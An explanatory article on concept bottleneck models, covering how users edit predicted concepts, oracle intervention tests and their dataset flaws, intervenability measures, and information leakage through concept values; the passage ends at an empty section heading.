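# Testing human intervention on concept bottleneck models: do edits work faithfully, and do they help users?

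## What a concept bottleneck model is and what editing a concept does

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine learning model that makes a prediction in two steps. It first estimates a set of concepts, which are attributes of the input that a person can name and check, such as "striped chest" in a photograph of a bird. It then computes a label, such as the species, from those concept values alone. A person who spots a wrong value can therefore overwrite it and have the model recompute the label without retraining. Researchers call this an intervention, or an edit.

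In 2009, systems for recognising faces and identifying animals were already predicting human-specified attributes and using them to choose a label, but neural networks that went straight from pixels to label soon became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived the earlier approach in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). They resized one layer of an ordinary neural network to have one unit per concept, and added a training penalty that pulls each unit towards the recorded value of its concept.

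x is the input, c the list of concepts and y the label. The concept predictor g maps the input to predicted concept values, ĉ = g(x). The label predictor f maps those values to a predicted label, so the whole model is ŷ = f(g(x)).

Koh and colleagues built such models for two tasks. The first uses 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species. In this task, g estimates 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and f picks the species. The second uses 36,369 knee X-rays. Here g estimates ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs and a narrowed space between the bones of the joint, and f uses them to grade the severity of arthritis. Radiologists use the same findings to assign the grade, so the task suits the method. The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays. It reduced accuracy slightly on the birds, where the best bottleneck model got the species wrong 19.9%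 of the time, compared with 17.5% for a standard network.

Editing is possible because the label predictor f receives only the concepts. If a network instead learns concepts as a side task, with separate outputs for the concepts and the label, overwriting a concept does not change the label. If f receives both the concepts and a direct feed from the input, an edit has some effect, but the effect is hard to interpret because the direct feed may still carry evidence about the edited concept.

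### Training schemes and the form of concept values

There are three usual ways to train the two parts. In independent training, g learns to predict concepts from inputs while f learns, separately, to predict labels from the recorded concepts. The two meet only at test time, when f has to work from g's imperfect estimates. In sequential training, g comes first and f then learns from g's outputs, so that f can adjust to the errors g tends to make. Joint training fits both at once by minimising, over the training examples, the sum

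L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ · Σ_j L_C(g_j(x), c_j)

Here L_Y measures the error on the label, L_C measures the error on concept j, and the positive number λ sets how heavily concept errors count. The model approaches an ordinary network that ignores concepts as λ shrinks towards zero, and joint training approaches sequential training as λ grows without limit.

The choice of training scheme matters for editing because people usually correct a concept with a plain yes or no. In independent training, f is trained only on recorded values of this kind. In sequential or joint training, f is trained on g's outputs, which have a different distribution, so an edit may give it a kind of value it rarely received in training. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 works on these models in *What's in the Bottle?* and found no dominant training scheme. They point out that edits after sequential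 training can behave unintuitively because the user does not know what values the concept predictor normally produces.

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) calls a concept soft when the label predictor receives its probability, a number between 0 and 1, and hard when the label predictor accepts only 0 or 1. Most published models use soft or other continuous values. These tend to give better label accuracy, partly through leakage, in which the exact numbers can carry information about the label beyond the concepts themselves.

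Some models pass on a logit instead, the unbounded score from which a probability is computed. No finite logit corresponds to "certainly present", so the designer partly decides what it means to "set a concept to 1". For their sequential and joint bird models, Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the concept's training scores for present and the 5th percentile for absent.

*Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) introduced the concept embedding model (CEM), which learns two vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent". The model mixes the two vectors, weighted by the concept's predicted probability, and passes the result to the label predictor. An edit sets that probability to 1 or 0, so the label predictor receives only the matching vector.

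### One edit in numbers

Suppose a model uses two soft concepts to tell sparrow species A from species B. Its label predictor is a logistic regression, and the weights below are invented. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) used the same general form of predictor in a real sparrow task with six concepts, including these two.

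logit = −1 + 3 × (striped chest) − 2 × (crested head)

The probability of species A is 1 / (1 + e^(−logit)). A striped chest counts in favour of A and a crest counts against it. For one photograph, g returns 0.2 for "striped chest" and 0.1 for "crested head". The logit is −1 + 0.6 − 0.2 = −0.6, so the probability of species A is 0.35 and the model answers B.

The user sees stripes in the picture and sets "striped chest" to 1. The logit is now −1 + 3 − 0.2 = 1.8, the probability is 0.86, and the answer changes to A.

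| Striped chest | Crested head | Logit | Probability of species A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (predicted) | 0.1 (predicted) | −0.6 | 0.35 |
| 1 (edited) | 0.1 (predicted) | 1.8 | 0.86 |
| 0.2 (predicted) | 0 (edited) | −0.4 | 0.40 |
| 1 (edited) | 0 (edited) | 2.0 | 0.88 |

After the edit, only the label predictor f runs again. The concept predictor does not, so the value for the crest stays at 0.1 unless the user changes that too. If f is linear, the logit changes by the change in the concept times its weight, which here is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4.

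In the third row, the user only confirms the model's estimate that the bird probably has no crest, but the probability still rises from 0.35 to 0.40. This happens because the concepts are soft, so confirming a prediction replaces an uncertain estimate with a certain value. With hard concepts, the estimates for crest and stripes would both round to 0 before reaching f. The model would start from a probability of 0.27, confirming the missing crest would change nothing, and correcting the stripes would raise the probability to 0.88.

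Users often cannot correct the label themselves, because stripes are easier to recognise than species. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs et al., 2024) gives a medical example. A doctor can override a diagnosis, but the relation between findings and diagnosis may be nonlinear and unknown to her. She can then supply a finding and let the model work out the diagnosis. The paper also notes that the new value may reflect what the person believes, which need not be true.

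### Correcting an error and asking "what if"

People edit concepts for two different purposes. One is correction, as in the sparrow edit above. Koh and colleagues describe another correction, in which a radiologist realises that a supposed bone spur is an image artefact and removes it from the concept list.

The other purpose of an edit is to test how the prediction responds, even when the model has made no mistake. A radiologist who agrees that the joint space is narrow can still set that finding to "normal" to see whether the predicted grade stays severe. In an example from Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, changing the size of a black bird with a black beak from medium to large, while holding everything else fixed, may change the predicted species from crow to raven. A correction succeeds if it improves the label, whereas a "what if" edit, which may well make the label worse, succeeds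 if it gives the person a more accurate idea of what the prediction depends on.

It is hard to tell from a log of clicks whether someone edited a concept to correct an error or to explore. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) gave participants sliders for editing concepts. They counted an edit as error correction if the person changed the concept only once for that case and moved it to within 0.1 of either end of the scale. They counted all other edits as "feature adjustment". Among clinicians with dermatology expertise, the split was nearly even, 48 edits to 45. The rule is a reasonable proxy, but it counts a cautious clinician's correction to 0.8 as feature adjustment, along with edits by someone who is just exploring.

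### A change in the model is not a change in the world

Editing "striped chest" overwrites the value the model predicted for that concept and leaves the photograph unchanged. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, distinguish this from manipulating the raw input, as when a user digitally enhances the dots in a picture of skin until the model detects them. The model runs a manipulated picture through g, whereas an overwritten value goes straight to f.

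Koh and colleagues say they study edits to a concept's predicted value inside the model and make no claim about changing the concept in reality. For example, suppose swelling is highly correlated with arthritis but does not cause it. Inducing swelling in a patient's knee would then have no effect on whether she had arthritis. But if the concept predictor missed swelling that was really there, correcting it could still improve the predicted grade, because swelling is good evidence of arthritis even though it isn't a cause.

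When an interface invites "what if" questions, users can easily mistake the model's associations for causes. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that uses both "cough" and "smoker" to predict lung cancer. A reader could wrongly conclude that less coughing would mean less cancer. De Felice and colleagues also object that most CBMs treat concepts as independent, so correcting "fire" leaves "smoke" unchanged. Their design arranges the concepts in a causal graph, so editing one updates those that depend on it.

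In the stricter setting of Havasi and colleagues, a person may correct a wrong concept but may not speculate about what would have happened had the concept been different, because the model does not capture causal relationships. The crow and raven example is still valid if the question is only how this classifier would label a different set of concept values, which f can compute exactly. But f was never trained to predict whether a treatment that removed a symptom would help the patient.

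### Faithful edits and useful edits

A person's edit to a concept is faithful if the prediction changes because of what the concept means. Separately, editing is useful if being able to edit concepts improves the person's final decisions, confidence in them, or speed in making them.

The edit in the sparrow example looks faithful because the invented formula gives stripes a sensible weight. It would be harder to interpret if g had learned to output 0.2 for unstriped birds of one species and 0.3 for unstriped birds of the other, and f had learned to use the difference. Setting the value to 1 would then add the stripes and also erase that hidden clue, and the final number would not show how much of the change came from each. The opposite fault is a model that barely reacts to edits. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) argues that a model which bypasses its own bottleneck should respond less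 to corrections and also less to deliberately wrong values. A faithful edit must therefore be able to make the prediction worse. If giving the model a false value for a relevant concept has no effect, the model probably made little use of the true value either.

Faithful edits do not guarantee that users benefit. Bogani and colleagues trained their label predictor independently, on recorded concepts, so it could not learn a hidden code in the concept predictor's outputs. This makes their edits about as close to faithful by construction as possible. Even so, roughly a third of the participants who could edit concepts never changed any, so edits could not improve their decisions.

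A model can also help people who cannot edit its concepts. In the sparrow task, participants with no support classified 73% of the birds correctly. Those who saw the predicted label and the concepts but could not change them classified 82% correctly, and those who could edit the concepts reached 83%. Most of the ten-point gain over no support therefore appeared without editing, which added only one point. Because the gain in the view-only group involved no edits, it is not evidence of whether edits to the model would be faithful.

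An unfaithful edit can even help a user. For example, if the model's predicted label changes for a bad reason, the surprise may make her look at the bird again and identify it correctly.

Laguna and colleagues call the user's ability to intervene on a concept bottleneck model a "compelling advantage" over other interpretable models, and Knab and colleagues treat it as a central property of the framework. But when Koh and colleagues first showed that corrections improve accuracy, they used an oracle that supplied the recorded value of each concept in place of a human expert. They suggested that a radiologist working with such a model might outperform either one alone, but said that showing this would take "more careful human studies".

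Those studies were slow to come. Furby and colleagues were still objecting in 2025 that the original gain was shown without human evaluation and might not carry over to real collaboration. The choice of data has not helped. Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed 123 papers published since 2020 and found that 72 used the bird photographs. They judged that correcting a concept in that dataset has no clear practical stake.

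## The standard test: replacing predicted concepts with recorded labels

Most published tests of concept edits involve no people. A program looks up the concept values that annotators recorded for each test image and writes them over the model's predictions. This procedure, called an oracle intervention, has been the standard test since Koh and colleagues used it in 2020. It has five steps:

1. Run the model on a test image, so that g predicts the concepts and f predicts a label from them.
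2. Choose one concept, or a group of related concepts such as all the wing colours.
3. Overwrite the chosen values with the recorded ones and leave the others as predicted.
4. Run f again on the mixed list and compare the new label with the recorded label.
5. Do this for every test image, then repeat with two concepts corrected, then three, and so on.

If S is the set of corrected concepts, f receives the recorded value c_j for each concept j in S and the predicted value ĉ_j for every other concept. The intervention curve plots label accuracy against the number of corrected concepts.

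The left end of the curve shows the model's accuracy with no interventions. At the right end, the oracle has replaced every predicted concept, so in a plain CBM the image no longer affects the answer. Accuracy there measures only how well f predicts the label from recorded concepts, so a model with a useless concept predictor could still score perfectly.

Researchers often condense the curve into one or two numbers. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), for example, reports the accuracy after n corrections in random order and the area under the curve, with n rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Both numbers depend on the order of correction, since the curve climbs sooner if the most informative concepts are corrected first. They also depend on what counts as one correction. On the bird task, Koh and colleagues let the oracle give the wing colour in a single answer, which can change several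 yes-or-no concepts at once.

### Correcting a logit

Step 3 is simple if f takes probabilities or yes-or-no values, because the oracle can copy in the recorded 1 or 0. If f takes logits, the oracle has to enter stand-in values, such as the 95th percentile for "present" and the 5th for "absent", which Koh and colleagues used.

Suppose that for "striped chest" these two scores are 2 and −5 (the figures are invented). Correcting the concept to "present" then gives f a logit of 2, or a probability of 0.88, and correcting it to "absent" gives −5, or a probability of 0.007. If the model had already given a plainly striped bird a logit of 4, or a probability of 0.98, the oracle's confirmation would lower the probability to 0.88. Rare concepts cause a different problem. Koh and colleagues kept attributes present in as few as 10 of the 200 species. When only about 5% of training images have an attribute,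 the 95th percentile falls roughly where the positive images begin, so the value for "present" may be a borderline score.

Koh and colleagues suspected that this ad hoc rule partly explained why some of their bird models responded poorly to correction. When they retrained the joint model so that f took probabilities as input instead of logits, corrections worked better, but the error without any correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

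### Results on knee X-rays and birds

The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), a long-running study of people who have knee arthritis or are at risk of it. Koh and colleagues tested on 11,320 images from 1,295 patients who were not in the training data. The models predicted a severity grade from 0 to 3, and the paper measured error as root mean square error (RMSE), which is in the same units as the grade. The bird photographs came from the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB). f was a small three-layer network for the X-rays and a single linear layer for the birds.

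Before any correction, the models made these errors:

| Model | X-rays: grade (RMSE) | X-rays: concepts (RMSE) | Birds: wrong species | Birds: wrong concept values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | – | 17.5% | – |

Koh and colleagues chose the order of correction for the X-rays by correcting each concept alone on a separate set of patients and ranking the concepts by how much the predicted grade improved. They then used that order for every test image. Correcting two concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. For the birds, they corrected groups of concepts in random order, so many corrections were probably irrelevant to the bird in question. Accuracy still improved substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups.

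Independent training gave the best results under correction on both tasks. On the X-rays, the independent model was slightly worse than the other two with no corrections and better than both with all ten concepts corrected. This is expected, because its label predictor was the only one of the three trained on recorded concepts, which are what the oracle supplies.

Neither label accuracy nor concept accuracy reliably predicted how well correction would work. The joint bird model had the lowest error of the three bottleneck models on both species and concepts, yet it gained less from correction than the independent model. On the X-rays, replacing the three-layer label predictor with a linear one left both accuracies about the same before correction but made correction less effective, for reasons Koh and colleagues could not explain.

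They also trained a joint X-ray model that gave very little weight to the concepts (λ = 0.01). Its predicted concepts were less accurate, and correcting them made the grades slightly worse. Poor concept accuracy is therefore a warning that corrections may not help, though high accuracy doesn't guarantee that they will.

### When the recorded concepts give away the label

CUB's original concept annotations are noisy because a single crowdworker, not a bird expert, labelled each photograph. Koh and colleagues cleaned them by majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half of the crow photographs were labelled as showing black wings, Koh and colleagues recorded black wings for every crow. Most later work has used this version, in which all photographs of a species share one list of 112 values.

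Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that each species' list is also unique. A complete set of corrections therefore identifies the species, and f can work as a lookup table. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) found in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* that correcting every concept reduced the error to 0% on CUB, but left it at around 29% on SkinCon, a set of skin images annotated by experts.

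The results are very different with the original annotations. Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers directly on the values that crowdworkers had recorded for each photograph, and the best one named the species correctly only 37.5% of the time. In a smaller test with 25 species and a single training run, Skirzyński and colleagues built a CBM on the original annotations. Its accuracy was 39.6% without correction, 42.5% with up to ten concepts corrected and 70.6% with all 312 corrected. These figures suggest that much of the large accuracy gain from correcting concepts on the standard version of CUB comes from the majority vote. They don't show how much a careful birdwatcher's corrections could improve a model's accuracy, because the crowdworkers made mistakes.

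The vote also produces "corrections" that nobody looking at the photograph could make. Saralajew and colleagues compared the species-level values with the crowdworkers' judgements and found agreement on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. Restricting the comparison to judgements the workers had marked as definite raised agreement only to 84%. Some of the disagreement comes from crowdworker error, and some from the vote erasing differences between sexes and plumages. In other cases the concept is out of view, as when the species-level record gives a leg colour for a bird whose legs are hidden.

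Koh and colleagues recognized the problem with hidden parts. They say that they corrected a concept only if it was visible in the photograph, but their appendix gives a different rule, which sets any invisible concept to 0 when it is corrected. A black tern whose wings are out of view still has black wings, but under this second rule f receives a 0 for "black wing", the value for a bird without them. Shin and colleagues tested the second rule on photographs for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly, so correction should have changed nothing. Instead, the error kept rising as they corrected more concepts, to more than seven times its starting level.

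Correcting a concept to match the photograph can make the model misclassify an unusual bird. Most black terns in CUB have black underparts, but a few have white ones. Shin and colleagues found that a model trained on the majority values tends to recognise the white-bellied birds only if their underparts are recorded as black. A user who corrected the value to white could therefore turn a right answer into a wrong one. The oracle never makes that correction because it supplies the majority value. Koh and colleagues called their own bird results optimistic because they assumed that experts make no mistakes and that all birds of a species look alike.

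The X-ray concepts differ from image to image, so they avoid the species problem, but some of their labels were filled in by assumption. Apart from joint space narrowing, the OAI recorded these findings only for participants who had at some point reached a grade of 2 or more on the original scale in at least one knee. Koh and colleagues, following earlier work, entered zero for everyone else. For those participants, the absence of bone spurs is assumed from the grade, which is also what the model has to predict.

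### The datasets behind the curves

These problems matter because much of the field relies on the same few datasets. Skirzyński and colleagues surveyed 123 papers and found that 72 used CUB. They checked the ten most common datasets for four faults. "Noisy" means that concept labels contain annotator errors or uncertainty. "Missing" means that some values were not recorded, as with "not visible" in CUB. "No clear use" means that correcting a concept would not clearly matter in practice.

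| Dataset | Task | Papers | Noisy | Missing | Subjective | No clear use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Bird species | 72 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AwA2 | Animal species | 22 | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| CelebA | Facial attributes | 21 | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| SkinCon | Skin lesion type | 15 | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Derm7pt | Melanoma | 10 | – | – | Yes | – |
| CheXpert | Chest abnormalities | 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
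| OAI | Arthritis severity | 6 | Could not check | Yes | – | – |
| PH2 | Melanoma | 4 | – | – | Yes | – |
| CEBaB | Restaurant rating | 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DTD | Material texture | 4 | – | – | Yes | Yes |

The three most popular datasets all lack a clear use. The medical datasets have one, but all except the OAI use subjective concepts, so two competent doctors might correct the same image differently. Another weakness of AwA2 and CUB is that every animal of a species has the same recorded concepts.

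Oracle corrections can still help where labels describe individual images. In Derm7pt, clinicians annotated seven concepts in close-up photographs of skin lesions. Skirzyński and colleagues trained a CBM on these concepts and found that correcting up to five of them raised its accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8%, averaged over five runs. CUB's species-level labels are therefore not the only reason correction helps, though they may well explain the size of the benefit on CUB.

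### Better than what?

An intervention curve compares a model with itself before correction. Skirzyński and colleagues argue that for decision support, where an expert makes the final decision with the model's help, the comparison should be with the best alternative. This is often a black-box model, an ordinary network that goes straight from input to label. Write c̃ for the list of concepts after correction, b for the black box, and P for the share of test cases in which the statement in brackets is true. The two measures are then

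Improvement = P(f(c̃) = y) − P(f(g(x)) = y)

Gain = P(f(c̃) = y) − P(b(x) = y)

At the error rates that Koh and colleagues reported, their independent bottleneck model would classify 760 of 1,000 bird photographs correctly without correction, and a standard network would classify 825 correctly. If a few corrections raised the bottleneck model's total to 800 (an invented figure), its accuracy would improve by 80.0% − 76.0% = +4.0 percentage points, and an intervention curve would show this rise. The Gain would be 80.0% − 82.5% = −2.5 points, so someone who wanted the right species would do better to use the standard network without corrections.

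Skirzyński and colleagues observed this combination in a synthetic task whose concept list lacked a relevant attribute. On the knee X-rays, however, the bottleneck models started out at least as accurate as the standard network, so any improvement made them more accurate than it. Koh and colleagues report that correcting some of the concepts made bottleneck models much more accurate than a standard model, but on the birds this result depends on the species-level labels.

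Gain is the more demanding measure in cases like the bird example, but it still favours the bottleneck model because the corrected model has received information from a person, or from an oracle standing in for one, and the black box has received none. A radiologist who checks ten findings on an X-ray has already done much of the work of grading it. To judge whether the model was worth her time, we would also need to know how well she grades alone, or with the black box's answer. An oracle test can't measure this because no person takes part in it.

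### Intervenability

Laguna and colleagues turned the intervention curve into a formal measure, which they call intervenability. It is the expected fall in the model's label loss after an edit:

Intervenability = E[ L_Y(f(g(x)), y) − L_Y(f(c′), y) ]

Here L_Y is the error on the label, as in the training formula for joint models, and c′ is the edited list of concepts. The measure averages this error over test cases and over edited lists drawn from π, a probability distribution that represents the editing strategy. If the strategy is to choose concepts at random and set them to their recorded values, the measure reproduces the usual oracle test. Other strategies can start with the concepts whose predictions are least certain, and in a study with people, the participants' own edits can replace π.

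In the sparrow example, setting "striped chest" to 1 raised the probability of species A from 0.35 to 0.86. If the bird is species A, the log loss (minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right answer) falls from 1.04 to 0.15, so the edit contributes about +0.9 to intervenability. If the bird is instead an unusual, striped member of species B, the edit is just as true to the photograph, but the loss rises from 0.44 to 1.95, a contribution of about −1.5. Intervenability averages over such cases, so a high value means that edits tend to help. It does not show whether any particular edit helped because of what the concept means.

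A low value is also hard to interpret. Laguna and colleagues note that a model need not respond to concepts unrelated to the label. Correction also won't help much if the model already predicts the concepts almost perfectly. A poor choice of which concepts to edit can keep the measure low too.

Laguna and colleagues wanted to let users edit concepts in ordinary networks, which have no concept layer. Their method first trains a probe, a small model that predicts the concepts from the activations z at one layer of the network. When a user supplies concept values c′, the method searches for new activations z′ that stay close to z but from which the probe predicts c′. The later layers of the network then compute a label from z′.

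Intervenability is differentiable, so it can also serve as a training target. The fine-tuning procedure minimises

(1 − β) · (label loss from z) + β · (label loss from z′)

where β, between 0 and 1, sets how much the edited case counts. In their experiments Laguna and colleagues set β = 1 and adjusted only the layers after the edited one, which left the probe and the activations it reads unchanged. The method needs concept labels only for a small validation set.

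On synthetic data in which the concepts fully determined the label, fine-tuned networks had intervention curves similar to those of a CBM. On chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, the task was to say whether an image showed any abnormality, and the concepts were 13 specific labels such as fracture and pneumonia. Oracle edits did not help the original black box, but they did help after fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned network outperformed the CBM. This task resembles CUB in that a corrected list of specific abnormalities largely answers whether there is any abnormality.

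### When models train for the test

Fine-tuning for intervenability trains the model to do well on what this test measures. Independent training does too, because it fits f to predict labels from recorded concepts and so minimises the loss at the right end of the curve, where the oracle has corrected every concept. A good score there on new images shows that f has learned a rule that generalises to them, but it is weaker evidence that the model would have used the concepts without being trained to.

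Some recent papers draw stronger conclusions from the curve. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) treats a steady rise in accuracy as demonstrating that its models "truly leverage accurate concept information". *TRACE* (2026) describes a CBM that assesses how brain tumours respond to treatment. Its developers trained it for "intervention consistency", then scored it by its average performance over one to eight oracle corrections. On the two data splits where the model was weakest before correction, correction added 14 and 26 percentage points. *TRACE* presents this as support for the training method and compares the behaviour to the selective refinement expected when clinicians review cases, but the test involved no clinicians.

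A rising curve doesn't show that the concepts mean what their names say. Suppose we gave each bird species a random code of 112 binary digits, named the digits "striped chest", "red wing" and so on, and trained f on the codes. Replacing predicted digits with recorded ones would eventually identify every species, so the curve would climb to 100% even though the names meant nothing.

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) reports a similar experiment, in which a CBM that used random words as its concepts matched a black box's accuracy on CUB because the labelling method marked each word as present only in images of a particular class. Accuracy dropped substantially when every image was labelled for every concept. The experiment measured accuracy without edits, but correcting a word tied to one species would also reveal the species.

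Training for the end of the curve also leaves the middle unprotected, and the middle is where real users are likely to be, since few people would check a hundred concepts. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, define the harm of correcting a set of concepts S as

η(S) = (average loss after correcting S) − (average loss with no correction)

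Verghese and colleagues measure harm as the rise in loss after a fixed set of oracle corrections, which is intervenability with the sign reversed. They studied models with an extra channel for information missing from the concept list. Training these models to do well after a full correction reduced harm in that case, but did not reliably prevent it when the oracle corrected only some concepts. They therefore added a penalty for any rise in loss as corrections accumulate. Training with both objectives made harmful partial corrections substantially rarer and smaller, without reducing concept or label accuracy. This helps anyone who has to correct a model one concept at a time. However, a smooth rise in accuracy as concepts are corrected may now reflect the penalty, so it is no longer independent evidence that the model's concepts are sound.

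A falling curve is often more informative. One comparison method in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* is a "label-free" CBM, which gets its concepts from automated tools instead of human annotators. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, its accuracy fell as the oracle corrected more concepts. The information f had learned to use in those concept values was therefore not what the recorded labels describe.

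## Hidden information in concept values

Suppose two bird species, A and B, both have black wings. A model estimates the concept "black wings" at 0.7 for photographs of A and 0.9 for photographs of B. Both values are above 0.5, so anyone who checks the concept will find it right every time. But the label predictor can learn that 0.7 goes with A and 0.9 with B, and so tell the species apart using a concept they share, which is an example of leakage.

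With invented weights, the label predictor might be:

logit of species B = 20 × (black wings) − 16

| Photograph | Black wings | Logit | Probability of B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species A | 0.7 (predicted) | −2 | 0.12 | A, right |
| Species B | 0.9 (predicted) | 2 | 0.88 | B, right |
| Species A | 1 (edited) | 4 | 0.98 | B, wrong |
| Species B | 1 (edited) | 4 | 0.98 | B, right |

When a user sees black wings on a bird of species A and sets the concept to 1, the value is true, but the model's answer changes from right to wrong because the edit erases the difference that the label predictor depended on. If the two species are equally common, confirming the wings on every photograph lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%. Rounding the model's own estimates would have the same effect, and a test described later relies on this.

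### How training produces leakage

Researchers noticed leakage soon after the first oracle tests. According to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025), early work by Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) and Havasi and colleagues (2022) showed that leakage occurs when the concepts do not fully determine the label and the input holds further evidence about it. Mahinpei and colleagues also found leakage with hard concepts, though less. A concept value rounded to 0 or 1 can still leak information through the concept predictor's errors. For example, if the predictor misses black wings mostly in one species, a 0 for black wings is evidence of that species.

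Independent training prevents this kind of leakage, so early work recommended combining it with hard concepts, but the combination lowers accuracy. Havasi and colleagues tried to recover the lost accuracy by adding a separate channel for the missing information and by letting each concept prediction depend on the others.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective. The concept penalty pushes each value to contain enough information to predict its concept, but does not stop it from containing other information. They point out that, in the worst case, the part of the model assigned to one concept could encode the entire image and still satisfy the penalty.

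This is clearest for models that use logits or vectors. When each concept is a single probability, the penalty does pull both 0.7 and 0.9 towards 1, so leakage raises the concept loss. In the worked case, the average concept loss is 0.23, compared with zero if both values were 1. But leakage also reduces the average label loss from 0.69, the loss for a coin toss, to 0.13. Under joint training, leaking therefore gives a lower total loss whenever λ, the weight on the concept loss, is below about 2.5. The incentive remains at larger λ, because training can bring the two values closer together and compensate with a larger weight in the label predictor.

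Experiments in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) fit this account. As λ increased, leakage fell and then levelled off above zero. Leakage was also higher when concepts were represented as logits, when the label predictor was too simple for the task, and when the concept list was incomplete. Removing concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.

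They give a clinical example of an incomplete concept list, in which a model recommends cancer treatment from biopsy images using concepts such as tumour grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not on the list, so the model may learn to encode evidence of spread in the value for grade. A clinician who corrects the grade then unknowingly changes that evidence too.

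Some recent models leak simply because they are linear. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that many designs compute concepts as a linear function of image features and the label as a linear function of the concepts. Two linear steps in a row are equivalent to one, so the model can work as an ordinary classifier whatever its concepts are called. Such models scored above 85% on a set of photographs in 100 classes when the "concepts" were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law. To address this, Tapli and colleagues propose putting a non-linear step inside the concept predictor.

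### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits. The mutual information I(a; y) is the amount by which knowing a reduces that uncertainty. Their concepts-task leakage score for concept i compares the predicted value ĉ_i with the recorded value c_i:

CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y))

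With two equally common species, H(y) is 1 bit. In the worked example, every bird has black wings, so the recorded concept gives 0 bits about the species, while the predicted value gives the full 1 bit. The score is (1 − 0) / 1 = 1, the maximum.

The subtraction matters when the concept is evidence for the label. Suppose 75% of species A have a crest and 25% of species B do. The recorded concept then gives 0.19 bits of information about the species. If the predicted value for "crest" correctly identifies 90% of the birds of each species, it gives 0.53 bits, and the score is 0.53 − 0.19 = 0.34. A model's overall score is the average over its concepts.

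The interconcept leakage score makes the same comparison between pairs of concepts:

ICL_ij = max(0, I(ĉ_i; ĉ_j) / √(H(ĉ_i)H(ĉ_j)) − I(c_i; c_j) / √(H(c_i)H(c_j)))

It is positive if, for example, the predicted values for black wings and crests are more closely related than black wings and crests are in the recorded data. Editing the wing value may then also remove information about the crest.

Makonnen and colleagues instead ask what the predicted concepts add once all the recorded concepts are known:

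I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

To estimate leakage, they train two classifiers to predict the label, one from the recorded concepts alone and the other from the recorded and predicted concepts together. They measure leakage by how much better the second classifier performs than the first.

The two approaches can disagree. For example, the value for "black wings" might also encode whether the bird has a crest, when "crest" is itself on the concept list. The concepts-task score counts this as leakage, because black wings alone should not reveal a crest. Makonnen and colleagues' measure does not count it, because the recorded concepts already include the crest. On the standard version of CUB, the recorded concepts already identify the species, so their measure would be zero for any model, however much its individual values leaked.

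Makonnen and colleagues tested their measure only on synthetic data. The measure generally fell as they reduced the hidden information they had built in, but the result depended on the type of classifier. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for a true quantity of information.

Parisini and colleagues also checked whether their scores predict what happens under editing. They measured the accuracy of a label predictor trained directly on the recorded concepts, then subtracted the tested model's accuracy after an oracle had corrected all its concepts. A large gap means that the model's label predictor depended on something the corrections removed.

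Across eight datasets, the correlation between this gap and the concepts-task score ranged from 0.49, on a set of skin-lesion images, to 0.84, and it was 0.72 on CUB. The interconcept score correlated somewhat less strongly with the gap on most datasets. The older oracle impurity score, which measures how well one concept's value predicts another concept, had almost no correlation with the gap on the skin-lesion images (−0.06).

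Ordinary accuracy can't replace such scores. Parisini and colleagues trained two CBMs on computer-generated pictures of coloured solids, one with λ = 0.1 and the other with λ = 0.01. Both predicted essentially every concept and label correctly. After a full oracle correction, the λ = 0.1 model still got every label right, but the λ = 0.01 model got only about a third of them right.

A model that gets worse under correct edits has therefore almost certainly leaked. But improvement under correct edits doesn't rule out leakage. Parisini and colleagues stress that some leaky models respond very well to correction, and concept embedding models (CEMs) are the main example. Their training often includes random oracle corrections, which rewards the model for putting extra label information into whichever of a concept's two vectors matches the truth. Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage.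 They found it on CUB and one synthetic dataset, but not on three others. Where it occurs, a correct edit can improve the label prediction partly because it selects the vector with more label information, regardless of what the concept means.

### Removing the hidden information

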